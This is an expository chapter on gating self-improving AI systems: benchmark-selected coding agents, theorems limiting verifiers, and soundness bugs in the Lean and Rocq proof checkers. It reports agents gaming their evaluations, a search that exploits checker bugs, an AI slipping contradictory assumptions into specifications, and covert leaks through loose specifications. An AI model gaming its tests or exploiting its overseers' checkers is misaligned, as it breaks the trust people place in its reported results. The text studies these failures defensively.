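A parent that estimates probabilities still has to reason about its successor. A designer can skip that reasoning by running the successor on a set of tasks and keeping it if it scores well. Several self-improving systems built around language models work this way. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to their tests because the tests don't satisfy D2. But these systems still keep some parts fixed and face other limits.

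### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proof requirement with a test on coding benchmarks. They argue that in practice one cannot prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool seems likely to help a coding agent, but it might confuse the language model using it.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

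1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

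An agent can edit its prompts, its tools and the order in which it uses them, but not the language model, the benchmarks, or the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive. The benchmarks serve as a specification and a checker, and the archive rules serve as an installation routine, so most of what corresponds to a proof core stays fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one. When the researchers used the original agent to make all the changes, progress soon slowed.

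The Polyglot results also show how selection inflates scores. On the 50 tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, so almost a third of the measured gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Such a drop is expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the top-scoring agent has usually been lucky as well as good. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used for selection and is probably somewhat too high. But much of the improvement is real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. With a different language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

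Researchers have also seen an agent game its evaluation instead of improving at the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Such a system would have a fixed core but no proof checker.

### Editing the procedure that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent looks for improvements by following a fixed procedure written for coding tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents stay fixed. The researchers also let the system edit how it chooses parents, but report only preliminary results.

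They tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tasks the agents never saw during development.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
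| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version isn't statistically significant. The initial score of zero on paper review is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain came from fixing that.

A transfer test provides the best evidence that the system improves its own method of improvement. The researchers moved meta agents from these two tasks to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing further. Within 50 rounds, a transferred meta agent raised the median score from 0 to 0.620, while the original meta agent made no progress. The transferred programs had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked. In one run, a note in the memory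 recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and the next version corrected this.

The evidence that such gains build on each other is weaker. After 200 rounds of unrestricted self-modification, systems that started with transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 on mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for systems that started from scratch. This difference isn't significant either.

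*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that an earlier system, *Gödel Agent*, also edits its own modification procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors, which change different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

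### How small errors add up

As with handovers, a small risk in every round adds up. If a test-based gate has an independent 0.1% chance per round of accepting a harmful change, the chance that it accepts none in 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 99%, the designer needs to cut the risk to about 0.001% per round. That is hard to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that the gate accepts at most one harmful change in 100,000, she would have to test it on about 300,000 harmful changes and see it reject them all.

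With a fixed proof core, a longer run is no more dangerous than a short one, as long as the core's assumptions hold.

An archive of older agents gives a test-based system some protection, because the system can return to one of them after a bad change. On SWE-bench, the lineage that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent included two drops in score. But an archive helps only with harm that lowers the score. If a change makes an agent delete its log files while still solving its tasks, the agent is still likely to be chosen as a parent, and its descendants may inherit the fault.

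The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since every round may use the same tests. If none of the tests includes an empty list, a sorting routine that crashes on empty lists can pass every round. Passing the same tests in more rounds therefore provides little extra evidence.

### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded while the system goes on improving forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the proposal in round n if that proposal is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires:

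- **Bounded risk:** δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- **Unlimited utility:** TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

Bounded risk requires the risks of all rounds to add up to a finite total. A constant risk of 0.1% violates this because the sum grows forever, but the halving schedule for handovers (0.5%, 0.25% and so on) satisfies it. The total is an upper limit on the chance that an unsafe change ever gets in. If the risk is 0.1% in each of 1,000 rounds and zero afterwards, the total is 1, which is finite, but the chance of avoiding every unsafe change is only 37%. Scrivens's description of a system with bounded risk as "almost surely safe" is therefore too strong.

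The requirement of unlimited utility rules out a gate that rejects every change. However, it depends only on how many safe changes the gate accepts, not on how much they improve the system.

The two requirements conflict when a gate relies only on a summary of each change, such as a test score, and safe and unsafe changes can have the same summary. Suppose the scores of both kinds of change are normally distributed with the same spread, but safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. To accept only 0.1% of unsafe changes, the gate must set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above their average score. That threshold is 2.09 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, so only 1.8% of safe changes pass. Over 1,000 rounds, the gate would accept about 18 changes even if every change were safe. If it halved its risk each round, as above, by round 20 it would accept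 only about two safe changes in a million.

The general argument uses L(x), the number of times more likely a summary x is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. The true positive rate is the total of L over the summaries that the gate accepts, weighted by how often unsafe changes produce them. A standard result called Hölder's inequality then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how much the two distributions overlap. In the example with normal distributions, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid choices. If δₙ = 1/n², then TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these values add up to less than 10. The gate can therefore be expected to accept fewer than ten safe changes, however long the system runs.

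Scrivens proves that the conflict is unavoidable when δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, given a technical limit on how far the distributions differ. But some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), also have a finite sum, and Scrivens acknowledges that a gate may meet both requirements under them. So the result doesn't rule out test-based gates in general, but their progress would be very slow. In the example, with a total risk of 1 spread over a million rounds, the best possible gate accepts about 87 safe changes.

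Real summaries may be less informative than this. Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three physical systems tested for a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). At a separation of 0.09, a gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes accepts about 0.13% of safe ones, which is barely better than chance.

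Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if the system's parameters stay within a distance r of a version already known to be safe. If that version has a safety margin m, and moving the parameters by one unit reduces the margin by at most K, then setting r = m/K ensures that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. If proposals fall within this distance often enough, the gate also accepts infinitely many safe changes.

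Scrivens concludes that gates should use verification instead of classification, but the distance gate also just accepts or rejects each change according to a measurement. It avoids the conflict because no unsafe change lies within distance r, so the distributions don't overlap in the way the theorem assumes. The important requirement is a region that the designer can prove safe. The accepted versions also stay within r of the original forever, so it seems odd to call their improvement unlimited. Under Scrivens's formula, a language model the size of Qwen-7B has room for about two training steps.

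### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Scrivens's limit depends on how similar safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. A theorem by Brian Moser and colleagues in *The Self-Improvement Problem* applies even if the gate can read the complete code of both programs. In its simplest version, a program p has a true score J(p) of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

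**Theorem (Moser and colleagues).** No gate that always halts can, for all programs p and q, accept the replacement of p by q exactly when J(q) > J(p).

1. Suppose there is such a gate, V. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on the proposal to replace p by q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. *Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way, and q always produces an output because V always halts.*
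3. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a replacement that is not an improvement.
4. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected a real improvement.
5. V is wrong in both cases, so no such gate exists. ∎

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for all programs. Their proof adds a specific candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

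Dropping the requirement to judge every candidate doesn't help. Suppose a search procedure can read the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement whenever the proposer's list contains one. The proposer can list a candidate that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. Picking the candidate makes it a non-improvement, and not picking it makes it the only improvement on the list, so the search fails in both cases.

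The theorem also covers a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible choices and return the more likely verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

A gate can still avoid accepting non-improvements if T is sound and the gate accepts q only with a T-proof that J(q) > J(p). But it misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose q outputs 1 and p runs forever. To accept q, the gate needs a proof that p never outputs 1. If T proved every true statement of this kind, we could decide whether any program outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't. No program can decide this for all programs. The gate can't miss only finitely many improvements either, because we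 could then add those to it as a list and get the same contradiction.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a gate will make mistakes on the proposals a particular system produces. The four-part program can still install any sorting routine that comes with a valid proof, though its gate would reject some correct routines that lack one.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

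Moser and colleagues also show how to recover both guarantees for a limited score. The designer sets a time limit for each program, a maximum number of proposals, and a time limit for generating each proposal. The score is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within its time limit. A search can run every candidate up to the limit and return the first one that beats the current program. This search always halts, returns only candidates that improve the limited score, and finds an improvement if the allowed proposals include one.

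The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the whole search to determine its output, but the search takes longer than the candidate's time limit, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

However, the limited score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks with a time limit of one minute each. The original agent solves all ten but takes two minutes on each, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update lets the agent solve one more task instantly but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. After one update, the agent solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails one, so its limited score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

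The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This happens without anyone trying to deceive the gate. A three-minute test limit would have revealed the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger time limit. These would still miss losses on tasks that the benchmark leaves out.

### How this differs from Löb's theorem

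The gate theorem and Löb's theorem both use self-reference, and both limit what a self-improving system can establish about its replacements. But the gate theorem is about deciding how arbitrary programs behave, while Löb's theorem is about a theory proving that its own theorems are true. A design change can therefore remove one limit without removing the other.

| Change to the design | Limit on deciding behavior | Löb's limit |
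|---|---|---|
| Accept that the gate will miss some improvements | No longer an obstacle | Still applies |
| Use tests instead of proofs | Still applies | Does not apply |
| Move to a stronger sound theory | The gate still misses infinitely many improvements | The new theory can vouch for the old one but not for itself |
| Set a fixed limit on running time or proof length | A gate can decide the limited score exactly | T proves that conclusions with proofs up to that length are true |

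In the archive example, the parent runs into Löb's limit even though it only has to judge one successor whose code it knows, not arbitrary programs. A program with a fixed core avoids Löb's limit, but it will reject some correct schedulers because T cannot prove them correct.

With a fixed core, the four-part program can keep installing components that behave differently from the old ones without losing its guarantee. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its next change will preserve safety, but a designer doesn't have to admit every possible change. The theorem therefore doesn't support the much broader conclusion some people draw from it, that AI is unverifiable and that a system can remain certifiably safe only if its behavior stops changing.

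A small proof checker can audit a far more capable system, provided that somebody has written a specification for the property being checked and the system can supply the proof. This contradicts the claim that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on. People have written both specifications and proofs for sorting routines and compilers. Nobody has yet written an adequate specification for "this system will not harm anyone", and Rice's theorem does not explain why that is hard.

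## How a fixed checker can be wrong and how errors are found

The guarantee for a fixed core depends on assumptions that nothing in the system tests. The checker's code may contain a mistake, the logic may be inconsistent, the computer may run the code incorrectly, or the specification may leave out something important. If nobody is allowed to repair the core, any such error is permanent and can affect every later replacement.

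### Defects in the checker's program

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Often the checker can be made to accept a proof of 0 = 1, and then it will accept a proof of any statement.

Rocq's developers keep a list of critical bugs in its releases since version 8.0. Debian's copy for version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, contains 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. Some are memory errors that nobody has turned into a false proof. The largest group, 19 of the fixed bugs, concerns the code that evaluates expressions, which the kernel uses to compare them. A mistake there can make two different things count as equal. One fast evaluator could mix up the alternatives of a data type that had more than 256 of them. Another translated two different names into the same name, which let a user identify True with False.

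Some of these bugs lasted a long time. A change in May 2006 introduced an error in how Rocq keeps track of *universes*, the levels that stop a type from containing itself. The developers fixed one case in October 2011, a more general one in August 2019 and a further variant that November. They found several other bugs while investigating ordinary bug reports, and one by running Rocq's standalone checker, coqchk, on a large library of mathematics.

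Many bugs on the list are rated unlikely to occur by chance. This is less reassuring for a self-improving program than for a mathematician, because the program keeps searching until the checker accepts something. If a bug gives short proofs of statements that are otherwise hard to prove, the search may well find it, even if nobody designed the program to cheat.

The list was also incomplete. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, version 8.20 introduced another soundness bug, in the test that every recursive definition eventually finishes. The test overlooked some cases where functions call each other, so Rocq could accept a definition that never finishes, and with it a number equal to its own successor. OSV published the entry in August 2026, and version 9.2.0 fixes the bug.

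Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, and nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in its whole release history. But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean 4's developers released fixes for seven soundness bugs in the kernel and module system, and for an eighth in the *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a program runs. People found at least five of the eight with the help of AI models. Lean (2026) credits one to Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's September 2026 release notes credit three to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used OpenAI's internal models.

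One of Selsam's bugs arose because the kernel saved time by storing pairs of expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, so the kernel could reject A = C when it compared them directly, yet accept it after matching the other two pairs. According to Lean's August 2026 notes for version 4.33.1, a crafted input could use this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. The fix was to store only the pairs that the kernel had compared directly.

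The best-known case began on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Lean's usual front end does check that part, so the disproof had to send its definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

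The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did check the part that the kernel missed, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Because the disproof exploited this bug as well as the kernel's, multiplying the two checkers' error rates is a poor way to estimate its chance of passing both. That method works for a false proof picked at random, which would have a one in a million chance if each checker independently accepted one in a thousand false proofs.

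Lean's developers point out that Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The search component of a self-improving program is an untrusted source, because a fixed core is supposed to work whatever that component outputs. A bug fixed within an hour of being reported does mathematicians little harm. But if nobody may repair the core, the program's owners would learn from the report only that they can no longer rely on the program's proofs.

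Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such bugs. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that tests are better at catching frequent errors with minor effects, while soundness bugs are rare and usually arise from error conditions the developer never thought of. It recommends independent checkers instead. A lack of reported bugs is also weak evidence of soundness, because the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked. Soundness bugs also occur outside Rocq and Lean. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

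### Defects in the logic

A checker can apply its rules perfectly and still accept falsehoods if the rules are inconsistent. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that such a theory proves a contradiction. Martin-Löf's later theories instead use a hierarchy of universes, each belonging only to higher ones.

Rocq's logic also depends on universes, and users can switch off the checks on them. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a bug that occurs when a user switches the checks off inside a module. The kernel leaves them off after the module ends, although Rocq reports that they are on again. A user can then prove a contradiction with a later version of Girard's paradox. The contradiction arises because the kernel isn't enforcing the rules, which are themselves fine.

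In other cases in Rocq's list, the error was in the rules. One library assumed that any two statements that imply each other are equal. Nobody noticed for years that this conflicted with Rocq's rule for deciding which recursive definitions to allow. According to the list, the library had been inconsistent "from the very beginning", in version 6.1. The developers removed the conflict only in October 2014, by tightening the rule. Another conflict, between the axioms for real numbers and a feature of the logic, lasted from June 2002 to October 2004.

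An independent checker will not catch this kind of error, because it will also accept the contradiction if it implements the same rules correctly. The usual remedy is to build a model of the logic in a stronger theory, as Harrison did for HOL. Lean's logic also has such a model, in set theory with additional large cardinals. The resulting consistency proof covers only the rules and axioms it describes, so a designer who later adds an axiom or a new kind of definition needs a new proof. The stronger theory may itself be inconsistent. An old logic with few features, such as PA or HOL, is therefore a sensible choice for a core that will never change, even if proofs in it are longer.

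### Gaps between the checked text and the running machine

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The firm had found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It was in a runtime function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel's rules. The proof relied on running compiled code instead of having the kernel derive the result.

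A runtime bug can also affect the kernel directly, because the kernel is itself a program. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object when none remain. In the bug that Selsam reported, this 32-bit counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could turn the resulting memory error into a proof of a contradiction. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on large numbers. Older versions of GMP contain errors that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used one of these versions until August 2026. Checkers that use neither Lean's runtime nor GMP don't have these problems.

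Thompson warned in 1984 that reading a program's source text cannot rule out a backdoor added by a compromised compiler, even if the compiler's own source text looks clean. One response is *diverse double-compiling*, which David Wheeler described in 2005. For example, a designer might have a suspect compiler and its source text, where the compiler's machine code is supposed to be the result of compiling that text with the compiler itself.

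1. She compiles the source text with an unrelated compiler. The resulting machine code probably differs from the suspect's, but if the unrelated compiler is honest, it behaves as the source text prescribes.
2. She uses this result to compile the same source text again.
3. She compares the output of step 2 with the suspect's machine code, byte for byte.

If the files match, the suspect compiler has no hidden additions unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching trick. The method requires compilation to give the same output every time, so the compiler cannot insert the current date, for example. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source text, so any mistake in the source text will be in both versions. For a fixed checker, the designer needs to make this comparison only once, for the compiler that built it.

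The other reply is a correctness proof that extends to the machine code, like those for CakeML and Milawa. Even then, something has to load and start the code. Myreen and Davis recount that for an earlier verified Lisp interpreter, Myreen put the verified machine code in a small C program and compiled that with an ordinary compiler. He then inspected the bytes to check that the compiler had not altered them.

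A proof about machine code also assumes that the processor matches its formal description. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results for some divisions. Running the same check on processors of different designs would probably expose a fault like this, but would not expose a mistake that all the designs share.

### Wrong specifications

When only the specification is wrong, no checker reports an error, because the proof is valid, the logic is sound and the computer works correctly. People discover the mistake only when they use the system or reread the specification.

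Chlipala illustrates this with a company's email server. An employee asks for a list of his messages, and the specification requires the server to return exactly those messages in any order, which lets it use whatever order they have on disk. But the server would still meet the specification if it looked at the boss's inbox and chose an order that depended on what it found there. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so one reply can carry more than 21 bits of information, enough for four letters of a secret message.

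Requiring a fixed order doesn't solve the whole problem, because the server may take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. Even if the total time is always the same, the server may write to memory at different moments, which another program on the same machine may be able to observe. The same difficulties affect a compiler that serves several users. A source program has many correct translations, and the compiler could choose among them in a way that reveals another user's code.

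Chlipala proposes a menu of acceptable deterministic behaviors, because banning all freedom would prevent a compiler from adopting new optimizations. Each item determines the answer completely, using only information that the user is allowed to see. For the email server, the menu might contain "newest first" and "alphabetical by sender", with a fixed rule for ties. The server picks one item and must keep to it. If it chooses before it holds any mail, the order cannot reveal anything about the boss's inbox. To prevent leaks through timing, the items must also make running time independent of secrets, as in Chlipala's work on compilers.

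In a self-improving system, however, each new version of the server could make a new choice. With two options each time, 1,000 replacements could leak up to 1,000 bits if the component that chooses can read users' mail. The designer would have to keep secrets from that component or fix the choice for all later versions.

The menu also protects only against leaks that its author has considered. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* adds that an observer may learn secrets from a machine's electrical and magnetic emissions, which few specifications mention. Somebody has to establish that every item on the menu is acceptable, which is easy when the items are orderings of a list. Chlipala also imagines a menu of plans for future factories in which every plan respects human rights, but choosing those plans would be most of the problem.

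### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can run independent checkers written by different people, replay the stored proofs, print the axioms that each proof uses, and have people who did not write the specification review it. The table shows which errors each of these four checks can reveal.

| Error | Independent checkers | Replay of stored proofs | List of axioms | Specification review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
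| Bug in one checker | Usually | Only with a different or repaired checker | No | No |
| Tampering by code that runs in the same process as the checker | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Unwanted axiom | If they restrict the axioms | If the replay restricts the axioms | Usually | No |
| Inconsistent logic | No, if they use the same rules | No | Only if an added axiom is to blame | No |
| Runtime or hardware fault | If they don't share the faulty part | On a different runtime or machine | Only if the list shows reliance on compiled code | No |
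| Wrong specification | No | No | No | Often |

Rocq's list marks at least 23 of its 49 fixed bugs as not affecting the independent checker coqchk, mostly because coqchk leaves out the fast evaluators. A checker with fewer features avoids many bugs but is slower on some proofs. But different authors may make the same mistake. One of Selsam's false proofs passed both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda, because both mishandled the same case when deciding whether an expression was a proposition.

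Writing a checker in a different programming language doesn't make it independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Lean4Lean did share the bug behind the Collatz disproof, but its developers' colleagues at Lean believe it avoided the one that fooled nanoda, so it is worth running both checkers. The Arena, a public project that runs many checkers on the same tests, particularly asks for more examples that checkers should reject (Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress*).

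The reviewer also has to keep the checkers up to date. After the Collatz case, Lean's July 2026 notice advised people who check possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. Nobody can upgrade the extra checkers if they belong to a fixed core. Keeping them outside the core allows updates, but people may then discover a false proof only after the program has installed the component.

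In an ordinary Lean session, a user's code runs in the same process as the kernel and can corrupt its record of accepted theorems. Replay sends the stored proofs to the kernel again in a fresh process. When Wieser, Morrison and Skrivan (2023) discussed one such false proof, Morrison confirmed that it failed on replay and added it to the replay tool's tests. The bug that Hulin found also requires malicious code in the same process, so it does not affect people who check proofs with Comparator.

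But replay with the same faulty kernel can repeat the error. Lean Kernel Arena's test "rec-missing-ih" contains a data type for which several kernel versions generate a faulty induction rule. They generate the same rule during replay, while checkers that construct the rule in their own way reject the file. Lean's August 2026 notes for version 4.33.0 therefore separate the bugs that affect Comparator from those that don't.

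If someone finds a bug in the checker, a reviewer can replay every stored proof with a repaired checker and see which components the program should never have installed. The proofs are worth storing even when the program's core cannot be changed, because the repaired checker can run on a separate machine.

Rocq and Lean can print every axiom that a proof depends on. Jason Rute (2025) thinks that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, so the designer of a fixed core should list the permitted axioms in advance and reject all others. Lean also uses an axiom to mark proofs that rely on compiled code. Lean accepts the false proof that Trail of Bits published, but the printed list shows that it depends on this axiom.

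A proof can be wrong even when its list of axioms is clean. Exploiting the termination bug in Rocq requires no axioms, so the printed list shows nothing unusual. The command that prints the list can also have bugs. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case where the command fails to report that part of a proof was built with universe checks off, although coqchk rejects the compiled file.

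**Review of the specification.** People who did not write a specification are more likely to notice what its author took for granted. They should read the exact formal text that the checker uses, including everything before the theorem. Rute warns that an AI may put contradictory assumptions there. For instance, a proof that a routine sorts "every list with both more and fewer than ten items" is valid but worthless, because no such list exists.

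Reviewers can also look for a faulty component that satisfies the specification, such as a sorting routine that always returns the empty list. They should also confirm that a known good component satisfies it. Neither test will reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of, and the reviewers may overlook the same things the author did.

Reading the proofs themselves helps most when the result is surprising, such as a disproof of a famous conjecture, because many people will read it. A proof that the latest scheduler meets its specification may have no readers. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. But the post's author has bet that within a year a false Lean proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny.

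## What is lost if the core never changes

A fixed core can have drawbacks even if it contains no errors. It will reject some good components because its logic cannot prove them correct, or can do so only with impractically long proofs. It will also keep enforcing its specification after people stop wanting what the specification requires.

### Proofs that only a stronger logic makes short

A gate that accepts only changes proved correct in one sound theory T rejects infinitely many improvements. Even when T proves a component correct, the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to store, although a slightly stronger theory can prove the same thing in a page.

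Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, credits Gödel with the first study of how long proofs must be, a short paper from 1936. Gödel measured a proof's length by its number of steps and compared arithmetic about numbers with arithmetic about sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on. A later version by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski is easier to apply here.

**Theorem (speed-up).** Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let α be a sentence that T does not prove. For every computable function f, T proves some sentence φ whose shortest T-proof has more than f(n) symbols, where n is the length of φ's shortest proof in T + α.

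Suppose f(n) is 2ⁿ and φ has a proof of 300 symbols in T + α. Every T-proof of φ then has more than 10⁹⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The extra axiom α can be as modest as "T is consistent", which anyone who relies on T already believes. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the theorem fails for some f, so that f(n) symbols are always enough. We can assume that f never decreases.
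2. Let χ be any sentence. T + α proves "α or χ" in a few lines, because α is an axiom. A program can calculate the length of that proof, n.
3. If T proves "α or χ" at all, it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. By checking every text up to that length, a program can decide whether T proves "α or χ".
4. T proves "α or χ" exactly when T + ¬α proves χ. So the program can decide, for every χ, whether T + ¬α proves it.
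5. T + ¬α is consistent, because T does not prove α, and it contains basic arithmetic. No program can decide what such a theory proves, so the assumption in line 1 is false. ∎

Replacing the checker with another for the same logic cannot remove this gap, because the argument applies to any kind of T-proof that a program can check. A faster checker may shorten many proofs, but some sentences will still have vastly shorter proofs in T + α.

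Pudlák describes the effect as well known. One example is the sentences Con(m), which rule out contradictions of up to m symbols. By Friedman's bound, T needs at least m^ε symbols to prove Con(m), for some ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the length grows only like log m if "T is consistent" is added as an axiom. If m is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.1, T needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, while the stronger theory needs a few thousand.

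But a sorting routine's specification doesn't mention Con(m), and the sentences "α or χ" in the proof above are just as artificial. Long proofs in practice have usually had other causes. In Milawa, the proof of one lemma shrank by a factor of about 4,600 between the first checker and the last, although the logic stayed the same. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) makes the general point that the length of a proof depends on how a theory is presented as well as on its strength.

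A designer can avoid many long proofs by choosing a convenient logic at the start. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports a comparison between PRA, a weak arithmetic without quantifiers, and IΣ1, which also allows induction on statements that a search succeeds. Some proofs are more than exponentially shorter in IΣ1. Two richer theories that also cover sets of numbers don't shorten proofs significantly further. They prove nothing about numbers alone that IΣ1 can't, so the speed-up theorem doesn't apply to them.

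A fixed core can also accept a proof that a T-proof exists, provided that T is Σ1-sound. In 2007 Rob Arthan asked on a mailing list for logicians whether there was any theoretical reason to expect this to shorten proofs. Solovay's *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* (2007) gave one. For any function f that PA can prove always returns a value, such as 2ⁿ, PA proves some sentence φ such that the smallest code of a PA-proof of φ is greater than f(m), where m is the smallest code of a proof that PA proves φ. A core that accepts proofs that a sentence is provable can therefore make some proofs much shorter without any new axiom about T.

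Harrison (1996) agreed that a prover must let people add specialized reasoning without risking soundness, but believed that LCF-style systems already did this with a fixed kernel. Later experience supports him for ordinary components such as compilers. People verified CakeML's compiler in HOL4 and CompCert in Rocq, and their main constraint was working time.

Verified checkers are an exception, since the correctness proofs for Candle and MetaCoq both needed extra assumptions. But the four-part program doesn't need such results if it requires only valid proofs from a new checker.

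The designer has to choose the checker's theory, T, before she knows what the program will need to prove. Set theory with large cardinals can prove more than Peano arithmetic, but it is more likely to be inconsistent.

### A specification that nobody can correct

Until 1994, Spanish dictionaries treated "ch" as a separate letter after "c", so *chico* came after *cuna*. That year the Spanish-language academies decided to alphabetize "ch" as an ordinary "c" followed by an "h", which puts *chico* first. Suppose the four-part program had started in 1990 with the old order in its specification. A routine that sorts words in the new order would fail that specification, and the checker would correctly reject it. The program might then keep producing faster routines for the obsolete order.

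In this example the specification was correct when the designer wrote it. A specification can also be wrong from the start, like the sorting specification that leaves out "the same items". In both cases a core that works perfectly preserves the mistake, and no proof can help, because the requirement itself has to change.

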